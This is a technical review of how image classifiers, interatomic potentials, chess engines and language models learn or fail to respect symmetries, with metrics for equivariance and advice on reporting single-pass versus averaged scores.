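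*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested how changes to pictures affect versions of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Rotation lowered accuracy only slightly, upside-down flips somewhat more, and changes of viewpoint and scale the most. On rotated pictures, one of the largest versions reached 57.4% accuracy and a small one 30.1%, though the larger model was also more accurate in general.

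Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked models whether the second image in a pair could be a rotation of the first. The table gives the share of true rotated pairs that two commercial models recognised.

| Images | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Sketches of objects | 84.8 | 73.2 |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70.2 | 55.1 |

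The models rarely matched two different images, so most errors were failures to recognise a true rotation. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the photographs and sketches were rotated by multiples of 90 degrees and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising familiar objects than on geometry. Comparing two images is a different task from labelling one consistently, so a low score does not show that a model would misname a rotated object.

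*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) points out that rotating or shifting a picture can change the correct answer to a question about where things are, so a model that changes its answer is not always wrong. None of these three studies searched for the worst transformation of each picture, so their scores probably overstate worst-case accuracy.

The features inside vision models can change even more than the answers. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, whose features engineers reuse for many tasks, by training a simple classifier on the frozen features to mark which object each part of a photograph belongs to. The overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.762 for upright photographs and 0.760 when a shift wrapped the picture around its edges. After a 90-degree turn, with the features turned back before classification, it fell to 0.456. Averaging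 over the four quarter-turns would give consistent regions for all four orientations, but two of the four views of any upright photograph would be sideways, and the network's features are much less useful for those.

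## Molecular simulation with models that only approximate rotational symmetry

At each step of a molecular dynamics simulation, a model predicts the forces on the atoms, and the program moves them slightly and repeats the calculation from their new positions. For water, a typical step covers half a femtosecond (0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so simulating one nanosecond takes two million steps. An image classifier that mishandles a rotation gets one label wrong, but in a simulation the error in one step changes the input to the next.

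When a molecule turns by a small angle, its energy changes by minus the torque on it times the angle. An isolated molecule has the same energy at every orientation, so the net torque on it is zero and its angular momentum stays constant. If a model's predicted energy depends on orientation, the simulated molecule is subject to a torque that does not exist in nature.

Errors accumulate faster over a simulation when they always point in the same direction. If every step adds a spurious push of size ε that way, the pushes total Nε after N steps, but if their directions are random, they total only about √N · ε. Over two million steps, the steady error is about 1,400 times the random one. A symmetry error that keeps its direction could therefore spoil a long simulation even if it is much smaller than the model's ordinary error.

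### Water as vapour, liquid and ice

Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024) ran the first careful test in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*. They used the Point Edge Transformer (PET), which takes the displacements between neighbouring atoms as input. PET is exactly invariant to shifts and to reordering of identical atoms, but it has to learn rotational symmetry from examples. They trained it on 1,593 snapshots of bulk water, giving each a new random orientation on every pass through the data. They then ran simulations with one model evaluation per step, and with predictions averaged over grids of 18, 36, 75 or 150 rotations.

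The hardest case was a single water molecule in a vacuum, because PET had been trained only on bulk water. The simulation stayed stable for several nanoseconds, and it conserved energy because PET derives forces from a predicted energy. But a spurious torque acted on the molecule almost at right angles to its angular momentum, so the angular momentum slowly changed direction while keeping its magnitude, like the axis of a tilted spinning top. Averaging over 36 rotations weakened the torque and greatly slowed this precession but did not stop it.

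The table gives the average difference between a single pass and the average over 150 rotations, for the system's total energy and for the forces. Energies are in millielectronvolts (meV).

| Structures | Water molecules | Energy difference (meV) | Force difference (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 64 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Liquid at 300 K | 512 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| Vapour at 300 K | 1 | 2.7 | 12.0 |

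In the liquid, PET's symmetry error was less than a tenth of its ordinary force error on the test set, which was 17 meV/Å. For the isolated molecule, the symmetry error was ten times as large as in the liquid. The energy difference of 2.7 meV is still only about a tenth of the thermal energy at 300 K. An orientation with energy lower by that amount would occur about 11% more often than it should. Langer and colleagues found a slight preference for some orientations in a long simulation, and averaging reduced it to the level of statistical noise.

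Averaging over rotations made almost no difference in the liquid. In a one-nanosecond simulation of 512 molecules, the molecules had no preferred direction even without averaging. The spacing of the oxygen atoms, the alignment of neighbouring molecules, and the rates at which molecules moved and turned were the same with and without averaging.

Ice was a more sensitive test, because crystals that differ only in the arrangement of their hydrogen atoms can have energies within 0.3 meV per molecule of each other. The single-pass model's relative energies for nine such crystals were off by about 0.02 meV per molecule. Both versions of the model then relaxed the crystals by moving the atoms to a nearby energy minimum, and the two sets of final positions differed by about 0.001 ångström.

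These results cover one architecture and one substance. Langer and colleagues suggest that rotations are easy to learn because they form a compact, low-dimensional group, which fits the earlier estimate of about 20,000 copies. The contrast between vapour and liquid suggests that the learned symmetry is reliable mainly where the training data are dense.

### Cheaper averaging for long simulations

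Averaging over 36 rotations at every step would require 36 times as much computation. Langer and colleagues avoided most of this by running the base model at every step and the averaged model only at every tenth. They could do this because the difference between the averaged and single-pass energies is small and changes slowly as the atoms move. In this kind of scheme, called multiple time-stepping, the program computes the difference between the averaged and single-pass forces at every tenth step and applies ten steps' worth of it at once.

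Ten steps then take 10 single passes and 36 averaging passes, or 4.6 passes per step. The same arithmetic gives the figures for the other grids.

| Rotations in the grid | Passes per step, averaging every step | Passes per step, averaging every tenth step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 18 | 2.8 |
| 36 | 36 | 4.6 |
| 75 | 75 | 8.5 |
| 150 | 150 | 16 |

Even 2.8 passes per step is a lot for a simulation that may run for weeks. The other scheme turns the whole system to a random orientation at each step, runs the model once and turns the forces back. The expected force equals the average over all rotations, so over many steps the orientation errors cancel much as random pushes do. Foit and colleagues' random shifts of a simulated grid worked the same way.

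This adds noise because each step in effect uses a slightly different energy function, so the simulation no longer conserves energy exactly. In liquid water, the energy drifted by a few tens of meV per molecule per nanosecond, and the every-tenth-step scheme drifted by a similar amount. A thermostat that gently rescales all the velocities controlled this drift. With it on, the average temperatures of the oxygen and hydrogen atoms stayed within 0.2 K of the 300 K target, and the liquid's structure and motion matched those of the averaged simulation.

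The random scheme suits long runs at a fixed temperature. It works less well for a lone molecule in a vacuum, where it would replace the biased torque with a fluctuating one, so the angular momentum would wander instead of precessing. It also suits relaxation poorly, because a relaxation stops when the forces vanish, and forces that change from one model call to the next may never vanish.

An earlier paper on PET proposed a way to make the average over rotations exact. The method attaches several sets of axes to each atom's surroundings, runs the network in each set and takes a weighted average. The weights keep the energy smooth, much like the weighted frames of Dym and colleagues. This is hard to apply to PET because its atoms exchange messages, and the axes at one atom do not match those at the next. Langer and colleagues identified two solutions. One is to treat everything that can influence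 an atom as a single large neighbourhood, which takes a great deal of computation. The other is to redesign the messages, which would produce a different network.

### A 730-million-parameter model without rotational symmetry

The water network was small and specialized. Bigi and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tested whether learned symmetry also works in a general-purpose model. They trained a 730-million-parameter version of PET on three large collections of inorganic materials. They first trained it to output forces directly, then fine-tuned it to derive forces from the energy. Predicting forces directly makes each query two to three times as fast, but the forces may not be consistent with any energy, so simulations that use them can gain or lose energy.

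The model was evaluated on Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark that tests how well a model identifies stable crystals and predicts heat conduction and the geometry of relaxed crystals. The headline scores come from averaging over a grid of rotations, and the table also gives the single-pass scores. Higher is better in the first column of numbers, and lower is better in the others.

| Model | Stable or unstable (accuracy) | Heat conduction (error) | Relaxed geometry (error) |
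|---|---|---|---|
| PET, averaged | 0.977 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| PET, one pass | 0.975 | 0.119 | 0.070 |
| PET with direct forces, averaged | 0.976 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| PET with direct forces, one pass | 0.973 | 0.216 | 0.099 |
| eSEN | 0.977 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| NequIP | 0.971 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| SevenNet | 0.971 | 0.192 | 0.062 |

The last three networks have rotational symmetry built into their layers and were among the best openly available models on the leaderboard. When Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's outputs, it matched or beat them on all three measures and had the best relaxed geometries in the table. Without averaging, PET's classification accuracy barely changed, but its geometry error rose by about a sixth, which would have put it behind all three.

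Rotational averaging left the heat-conduction error unchanged when PET derived its forces from the energy, and lowered it from 0.216 to 0.197 with direct forces. Correcting the calculation of crystal vibrations mattered more. This calculation moves an atom by a small distance d and measures the resulting force. In a perfectly symmetric model, there is often no force on the atoms of a symmetric crystal at rest, so one displacement is enough. An unconstrained model may leave a small residual force r, which adds an error of r/d to the calculated stiffness. Bigi and colleagues moved each atom both ways and took (F(d) − F(−d))/2d, in which r cancels. They found this crucial for non-equivariant models, since it can more than halve the error. Like rotational averaging, it averages over transformed inputs, but it needs at most twice as many force calculations.

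A PET model with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven parts of a molecular test set and lower force errors on five. eSEN had lower force errors on the other two, water and amino acids in solution. PET also offered a better combination of speed and accuracy than the equivariant models in the comparison, though Bigi and colleagues say that further tuning of either kind of model, or of its software, could change this.

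### Crystals that lose their symmetry

Titanium shows how a tiny asymmetry can change which crystal structure a calculation produces. At high temperatures, thermal motion stabilizes a body-centred cubic (BCC) structure, in which atoms sit at the corners and centres of cubes. In a calculation without thermal motion, a hexagonal structure has lower energy and BCC is an unstable equilibrium, so a slight push can move the atoms out of it.

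With an exactly symmetric model, the forces on the atoms of the unstable cubic crystal are zero and the stress on its cell is the same in every direction, so relaxation can change the cell's size but not its shape. PET predicts a stress that differs slightly between directions. When Bigi and colleagues let the crystal relax freely, this difference caused a distortion that grew until the structure was close to face-centred cubic, which has atoms at the corners and face centres of the cube. The hexagonal crystal, which is stable, changed only slightly.

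Averaging over rotations and inversion delayed the collapse of the BCC crystal but did not prevent it. A smaller initial push still causes a distortion that grows if nothing opposes it. For example, if each relaxation step enlarges the distortion by 10% and averaging makes the first push 100 times smaller, the crystal needs only about 48 more steps to reach the same distortion.

If the crystal's symmetry is known, one run of the model is enough to remove the push altogether. Each rotation or reflection in the symmetry group of a BCC crystal maps the crystal onto itself, so the transformed copies differ only by shifts and reordered atoms, which PET ignores. The program can therefore run the model once, apply each rotation or reflection to the output, and average the results. This discards the part of the forces and stress that does not fit the symmetry. When Bigi and colleagues constrained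 the relaxation in this way, titanium stayed BCC.

Which behaviour is better depends on the user's purpose. The constrained BCC crystal correctly has unstable vibrations, and the structure reached by free relaxation has none. Bigi and colleagues consider the symmetry breaking benign and possibly useful, since it can move a calculation away from an unstable structure. However, a researcher studying high-temperature titanium wants the BCC crystal, which an automated search could replace without warning. The distortion also starts because of the model's error rather than the physics.

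One study relaxed 256,963 candidate crystals and used software to check whether each one kept its original symmetry. The software treats atoms as symmetric if they are within a set tolerance of the exact positions. The table gives the percentage of crystals that kept their symmetry.

| Model | Tolerance 0.01 Å | Tolerance 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Forces from the energy | 70 | 88 |
| Direct forces | 16 | 81 |
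| Direct forces, averaged over rotations and inversion | 77 | |

With direct forces, most of the lost symmetry came from very small displacements, since the share of crystals that kept their symmetry rises from 16% to 81% at the looser tolerance. Averaging had almost as large an effect at the strict tolerance. With forces derived from the energy, 12% of the crystals, or about 31,000, had lost their symmetry even at 0.1 ångström. An exactly symmetric model would keep the symmetry of nearly all of them, including those that should lose it. The 12% therefore includes both errors and cases like titanium, where the symmetric structure is unstable, and the figures do not separate the two.

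The tolerance can also affect which crystal structure a researcher reports. When the model with direct forces relaxed hexagonal titanium, the software labelled the result triclinic, the least symmetric class, at a tolerance of 0.001 ångström, orthorhombic at 0.01, and hexagonal at 0.1. Programs that calculate vibrations use this label to choose which directions to plot, so a wrong label can make the plot look very different, though it doesn't affect totals over all directions. Bigi and colleagues recommend looser tolerances or rotational averaging for free relaxations, especially with direct forces.

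### Confidence and its critics

Bigi and colleagues conclude that accurate unconstrained models "can be applied with confidence", given these corrections. They also note that the quantum-mechanical programs that produce the training data often break symmetry slightly, because they calculate on a fixed grid of points in space. Researchers have long checked for such errors and corrected them.

Further measurements on PET explain why its symmetry error has so little effect on accuracy scores. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, from the same laboratory, compares the equivariance error on each structure with the model's total error. The median ratio was 10% for energies, 31% for direct forces and 26% for direct stresses. By the identity for squared error, the symmetry error and the remaining error add in squares, so a symmetry error that is 31% of the total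 accounts for about 10% of the squared error. Removing it completely would lower the typical force error by only about 5% and the typical energy error by about half a percent. Accuracy benchmarks are therefore poor at detecting the orientation errors that matter in a titanium relaxation.

The same paper found that energies and forces are among the easier targets. When PET was trained on a quantity that changes sign when a molecule is mirrored, it made no progress for about 120 passes through the data, and then its error fell steeply. On a very finely detailed component of the electron density, the standard network learned nothing in 2,000 passes. Its equivariance error still fell, because its outputs shrank towards zero. Adding more detailed directional information to the inputs solved the problem. Good results on energies are thus weak evidence that an unconstrained model will learn the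 symmetry of some other property.

Training can reduce the remaining error without any averaging at inference. *Orb-v3* (2025), a family of non-equivariant models, adds a training penalty called equigrad, which acts on the rate at which the predicted energy changes as the structure rotates. This rate is the spurious torque on the isolated water molecule, with its sign reversed. For PET, the researchers refitted only the final layer's weights to reduce both the ordinary error and the variation over rotations. This took about as much computation as one averaged prediction for each training structure. It halved the symmetry error of the stress while increasing the ordinary error by less than 1%, but improved the other outputs only modestly, probably because augmentation had already removed most of their symmetry error.

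Langer and colleagues concede that no amount of testing can rule out a structure on which a model with approximate symmetry gives a grossly unphysical result. Defenders of exact symmetry can point to this risk, and better averages do not remove it. Langer and colleagues suggest occasionally computing the averaged prediction during a simulation and monitoring its difference from the unaveraged one. This can catch a failure when it occurs but cannot exclude one beforehand. A network with built-in symmetry cannot fail in this way, although it can still predict the wrong energy. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, gave a large PET model a score of zero for rotational equivariance on a strict scale from 0 to 1, but they do not rule out any type of architecture.

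The critics also dispute that exact symmetry takes too much computation. Equivariant networks combine features that carry directional detail up to some maximum degree, and the computation for the direct method grows as the fifth power of that degree. Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe exact methods that need only the third power, and in benchmarks the running time grew more slowly still. They see no evidence that combining features requires giving up exact symmetry. They add that a model without the symmetry has more to learn. In one simple expansion, a term that combines four directional features has 625 coefficients, and symmetry leaves only five of them free.

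Lysogorskiy and colleagues accept other reasons for leaving symmetry out of a model, such as a freer choice of non-linear functions and easier training. Transformers also run efficiently on current graphics processors because they consist almost entirely of dense matrix products. The group does not regard that advantage as fundamental, because its own equivariant GRACE models were among those with the best trade-off between accuracy and computation at the time of publication.

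The laboratory that developed PET is also working on models with built-in rotational symmetry. In *Overcoming the limitations of body-ordered potentials for atomistic machine learning*, Bigi, Domina and colleagues (2026) describe SPACE, a network that builds this symmetry into its layers through an efficient form of matrix multiplication. SPACE learns inversion symmetry from augmented data; building it in would require about four times as much computation for those products. A user who needs exact inversion symmetry can average the predictions over the structure and its inverted copy, which requires one extra pass. They have not yet published benchmark results for SPACE, so its accuracy is not yet known.

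## What an averaged score conceals and how to test for it

Orbit averaging splits each output of a base model f into two parts, the orbit average f̄ and a remainder r:

f(x) = f̄(x) + r(x), where r sums to zero over every orbit.

When the average covers the whole orbit, the averaged score depends only on f̄. Two base models with the same orbit average therefore get the same averaged score on every test set and under every metric, even if one model's predictions vary much more across the orbit. This is true of models A and B from the earlier example, which both average 0.675. Multiplying r by ten would make the base model far more erratic without changing the averaged score. With a majority vote, only the winning answer counts, so a 9–7 win scores the same as a 16–0 win.

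### Where the base model runs alone

An averaged score can overstate the accuracy a user will get if they drop the averaging to save computation. For example, a company that chose the Tiny Recursive Model for its 40% on ARC puzzles with voting would get about 29% if it ran the model only once per puzzle.

Embeddings are a less visible case. Many systems use embeddings from someone else's network for search or as input to a new classifier. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that a classifier can be invariant even if the features it relies on are not. In their experiments, ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated digits seemed to become invariant in the final layers. Consistent labels are therefore weak evidence of consistent embeddings.

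Averaging the final answer also leaves the steps that led to it unchanged. A chess engine may evaluate hundreds of later positions to judge one position, and averaging its final score over orientations of the board does not make those evaluations consistent. Similarly, a language-model agent that edits a file halfway through its reasoning acts on one wording of the task, before any vote across wordings takes place.

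Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, which do not contain the averaging. Symmetry built into the layers survives fine-tuning. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned a rotation-equivariant potential, a model of the energy and forces of atoms, on 572 calculations for one material. With all the weights free to change, the model had the lowest force error of the three fine-tuned versions, but its simulation of a related sulphur crystal failed within 140 steps. The model still passed the symmetry tests to numerical precision. A symmetry that a network learned from data has no comparable protection, though they did not fine-tune such a network.

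Disagreement among a model's predictions on transformed copies of an input does not matter in a product whose provider controls every call, always averages, and uses only the final output. The averaged predictor is then the system, and its parts no more need to agree than the members of an ensemble do. The error identity supports this, since averaging removes the variance over the orbit. The argument is much weaker for a model with public weights, because the provider cannot know what others will build on it.

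### Counting changed answers

With N test inputs, the flip rate and a finer count, agreement, are:

flip rate = (1/N) × (number of inputs whose answer changes somewhere on the orbit)

agreement = (1/N) Σ (share of the input's versions that get its most common answer), summed over the inputs.

Dong and colleagues call the second quantity "orbit same prediction". It can differ between pictures that count equally toward the flip rate. Suppose a network labels the four quarter-turns of one picture "shirt", "shirt", "shirt" and "coat", and gives the four quarter-turns of another picture four different labels. Each picture adds one to the count of flips, but the agreement is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

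Dong and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.927 for a small network on pictures of clothing, so 7.3% of the rotated versions got a minority label. A picture whose label changes with rotation has one to three minority labels among its four versions, so the flip rate could have been between about 10% and 29%. Expanding a smaller network with rotated copies of its filters and training it further raised agreement to 0.968. Minority labels fell by more than half, but this was barely visible in accuracy, which rose only from 79.0% to 80.0%.

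Neither count reflects confidence. A drop in probability from 51% to 49% can flip a label, but a drop from 99% to 51% is not counted.

### Measuring how far the outputs move

Kvinge and colleagues measure the size of the change instead. Their G-empirical equivariance deviation, or G-EED, for a set D of test inputs is

G-EED = (1/(|D||G|)) Σ m(f(g·x), g·f̂(x)), summed over all inputs x and transformations g.

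Here m is a distance that the tester chooses. For an invariant task, f̂(x) is the orbit average, so if m is squared distance, the G-EED equals the variance V averaged over inputs. For force vectors and other outputs that every transformation changes, f̂(x) is the model's output on the original input.

For class probabilities, Kvinge and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For embeddings, they divide the deviation by the typical distance between the embeddings of different inputs. Without that step, a network could halve its deviation by halving every embedding.

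The choice of distance measure can reverse a ranking of networks by invariance. Kvinge and colleagues compared networks on handwritten digits at eight rotations. Networks with built-in rotational symmetry had more consistent embeddings than ordinary networks by straight-line distance, but less consistent ones by cosine similarity, which compares only directions. On several datasets, untrained networks looked more invariant than either kind of trained network when judged by class probabilities, probably because they barely respond to their input, but their embeddings were much less invariant. A low deviation is therefore hard to interpret without an accuracy figure.

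Cosine similarity has a further problem inside a network. Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, points out that it rises when the activations have a large mean. The patterns (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 2 to every number raises it to 0.8, although the patterns are no more alike. Correlation stays at 0 because it subtracts the means first.

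G-EED requires a known group with a known effect on the outputs, so it does not cover, for example, background changes or the effect of a colour change on a hidden layer.

For continuous transformations, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use a rate of change. If g_t is a rotation by a small angle t, the Lie derivative of the model is

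Lf(x) = d/dt [ g_t⁻¹·f(g_t·x) ] at t = 0.

For an output meant to be invariant, the Lie derivative Lf(x) is how fast the output changes as the image x starts to rotate. The local equivariance error is the mean of ‖Lf(x)‖² over the inputs, divided by the number of outputs. The penalty in Orb-v3 uses the same kind of derivative, applied to a molecule's energy.

The derivative follows the chain rule, so Gruver and colleagues could split the error among the layers. Much of it came from aliasing, where a pattern too fine for the pixel grid shows up as a coarser one. A wave with nine cycles across ten pixels looks like a wave with one cycle, and it appears to move left when the picture shifts right. Tests that shift pictures by whole pixels do not detect this error. Across hundreds of pretrained image models, larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant, and vision transformers were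 often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks.

The derivative describes only small transformations around the test inputs. A model could give the same answer at every angle within 10 degrees of upright and a different answer at 90 degrees. The method also does not apply to discrete transformations, such as mirroring an image or reordering answer options.

Chiu, Sharp and Bloem-Reddy (2024), in *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry*, turn the question into a statistical test. The tester runs the model on a sample of transformed inputs and computes a statistic T that is sensitive to asymmetry. The tester then applies fresh random transformations to the sample B times, runs the model again and recomputes the statistic. If the model is symmetric, the original T should look like the others. The p-value is

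p = (1 + number of recomputed statistics at least as large as T) / (1 + B).

If 2 of 100 recomputed statistics are at least as large as T, p is 3/101, or about 0.03, and a test at the 5% level rejects symmetry.

Chiu and colleagues used this test on two digit classifiers during training, with 100 images per test and 1,000 repetitions. For the classifier trained on rotated digits, the test rejected invariance about 5% of the time after the 30th pass through the data, as expected for an invariant model. The rejection rate for the other classifier did not clearly settle.

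A p-value does not measure the size of the asymmetry. The test can miss a serious asymmetry if the sample is small, and will detect a harmless one if the sample is large enough. Repeating the test during training also raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Sixty-four potentials on one scale

Hänseroth and Dreßler compared 64 pretrained potentials on fourteen properties that the true energy of any set of atoms must have, so they needed no reference calculations. Each test gives a score

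S = exp(−d/λ),

where d is the departure from the exact property and λ is a fixed scale. In the rotation test, they turn a cluster of 13 atoms to eight random orientations. They then add the average change in energy, in meV, to the average error in the rotated-back forces, in meV/Å. That sum is d, and λ is 1.

Most models with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, and many scored 1.000. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP models, which learn the symmetry from data, scored close to zero. All 64 models have small reported energy and force errors, so this difference hardly shows in accuracy tables.

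The size of the contrast depends heavily on λ. The table applies the rule to several values of d, with the published scale and two looser ones. The last two rows are only illustrations because they use Langer and colleagues' energy and force differences for a water model, which compare a single pass with an average over rotations on other structures.

| Combined error d | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 100 |
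|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 7.1 (water test set) | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 14.7 (single water molecule) | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.86 |

With λ = 1, a model that reproduced the properties of liquid water almost perfectly would score zero. The strict scale shows well whether a symmetry is exact, but it cannot rank models that learned their symmetry, because errors of 7 and 15 both round to zero. A score of zero also does not indicate whether a simulation will go wrong, because that depends on the use, as the titanium case showed. Errors in physical units would be more useful to someone choosing a model.

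The division between built-in and learned symmetry is also less clean than the main result suggests. Two versions of EquiformerV2, an equivariant transformer, scored 0.05 and 0.02, and one version of eSEN scored 0.725. Approximations inside the layers are a more plausible cause than rounding in 32-bit arithmetic, which can lower a score slightly but is unlikely to explain a score of 0.05. Symmetry is therefore worth measuring even when the design is supposed to guarantee it.

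Exact symmetry under rotations also does not guarantee symmetry under mirror images. DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotation but 0.035 on a test that compares the stress in a crystal with the stress in its inverted copy. That test's scale is strict too, since a 0.3% discrepancy gives a score of 0.05.

The overall ranking uses the geometric mean of the fourteen scores, so a single failure lowers it sharply. One complete failure and thirteen perfect scores would give an overall score of 0.14. The largest PET model scored 0.11 overall, but its arithmetic mean was 0.75. Hänseroth and Dreßler suggest adding rotated copies to the training data as an easy remedy. PET's developers already train on random rotations, so this is unlikely to be enough for PET.

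### Chess positions without an answer key

Humans cannot reliably check a strong chess engine's evaluation of a single position, so *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests whether the evaluations are consistent with one another. Rotating or mirroring the board does not change the game when a position has no pawns and no castling rights, so such a position has the same eight symmetries as a photograph of tissue.

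They generated 200,000 such positions for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, and compared its evaluations across the symmetries. The evaluations, which run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of positions, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. As with the potentials, the disagreement rate depends on the threshold. Most of the disagreements were small, but a few were blunders that a beginner could recognise.

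When Fluri and colleagues increased the look-ahead search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 evaluated positions, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

A tester could instead use the same eightfold computation for an orbit average, with a 400-position search for each orientation. The averaged evaluations would agree exactly across orientations, so this check would find no failures, even if averaging brought them no closer to the truth. The check is therefore informative only if the tester runs it on the engine before averaging.

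Random sampling also missed some of the worst cases. With 1,600 evaluated positions, a search that evolved positions to maximise the disagreement found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. Stockfish, the other chess engine tested, was consistent on most positions but failed some checks of every type.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which extends such tests to language models that evaluate chess positions, describes two earlier studies. One group examined more than 40,000 positions and found clear deviations for every symmetry and rule it checked. Another used deeper searches, positions from real games and several versions of Stockfish, and found the engine much more consistent. Part of the inconsistency in such tests may therefore come from shallow searches and artificial positions. Leela's 20.2% also comes from artificial positions, so it doesn't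 measure the rate in ordinary games.

Fluri and colleagues found much more inconsistency in language models that forecast future events. GPT-4's probabilities for paraphrases of the same question differed by more than 0.2 on 12.5% of questions, and GPT-3.5's on 30.8%. Variation between repeated answers to the identical question accounted for less than a fifth of these differences. Both models are now old, but one result probably still matters because it shows that consistency under one kind of change is poor evidence of consistency under another. A prompt that made GPT-4 consider each question together with its negation reduced large contradictions between the two from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

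### Disagreement as evidence of error

If two equivalent positions get evaluations a and b, the true value is the same for both, so at least one evaluation is wrong by at least |a − b|/2. The same reasoning gives three limits that need no answer key, as long as the correct answer really is the same for every version:

- The base model's mean squared error is at least V, the variance of its outputs over the orbit.
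- Its accuracy on a random version is at most its agreement.
- Its worst-version accuracy, meaning worst-case accuracy over the orbit, is at most 1 minus the flip rate.

For example, Maya a1 changed its answer on 25.8% of questions when the options were reordered, so it was right under every order on at most 74.2% of questions.

These limits apply to the base model. The averaged answer can be right even when the versions disagree widely, as the vote on edge counts usually was. Disagreement therefore proves that the model is wrong on at least one version of the input, but only suggests that the average may be wrong.

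To check whether disagreement predicts errors, a tester can group labelled inputs by how closely the predictions for their augmented versions agree, then compare the vote's accuracy across the groups. If the vote is right 95% of the time when it is unanimous and 60% of the time when it is close, a user can send inputs with close votes to a person or a stronger model. For language models, the tester should also repeat identical prompts, because some of the disagreement is random variation between samples.

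Averaging discards the spread of the outputs, which can warn of an error, unless the system records it. Recording it takes no extra passes, since the system has already computed every output. This is an advantage over a network with exact symmetry. Such a network gives the same output for every version of an input, whether right or wrong, so it provides no warning. Training with a consistency penalty also weakens the signal.

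### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a model meant to respect a symmetry should report five figures: single-pass accuracy, averaged accuracy, worst-version accuracy, flip rate and the number of passes averaged. Two invented classifiers show why the usual figures are not enough. Each labels 100 photographs at four quarter-turns, and a majority vote decides the averaged answer. Both models mislabel 10 photographs, each with the same wrong label at every rotation. Model C gets the other 90 right at every rotation, while model D gets them wrong only when they are upside down, so both have an averaged accuracy of 90%.

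| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass, upright photographs (%) | 90 | 90 |
| Vote over four rotations (%) | 90 | 90 |
| Worst version (%) | 90 | 0 |
| Flip rate (%) | 0 | 90 |
| Passes per voted answer | 4 | 4 |

Model D has the same accuracy as model C both with and without averaging. A single pass on a randomly turned photograph would be right only 67.5% of the time, so the report should also state which version the single pass used.

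A report of the test results should list the transformations and how many the tester tried, since a partial search understates the flip rate and overstates worst-version accuracy. For forces and other continuous outputs, it should give the equivariance error in physical units instead of the flip rate, and the largest error over the orbit instead of worst-version accuracy.

Worst-version accuracy can be too harsh if it counts transformations that few users will ever submit, such as upside-down photographs, so it makes sense to choose transformations that suit the use. But that is a weak reason to omit the figure for transformations the average already includes, since whoever computes the average is treating those versions as equivalent. The tester also already has the necessary outputs, so the extra figures require some bookkeeping but no further passes through the model.
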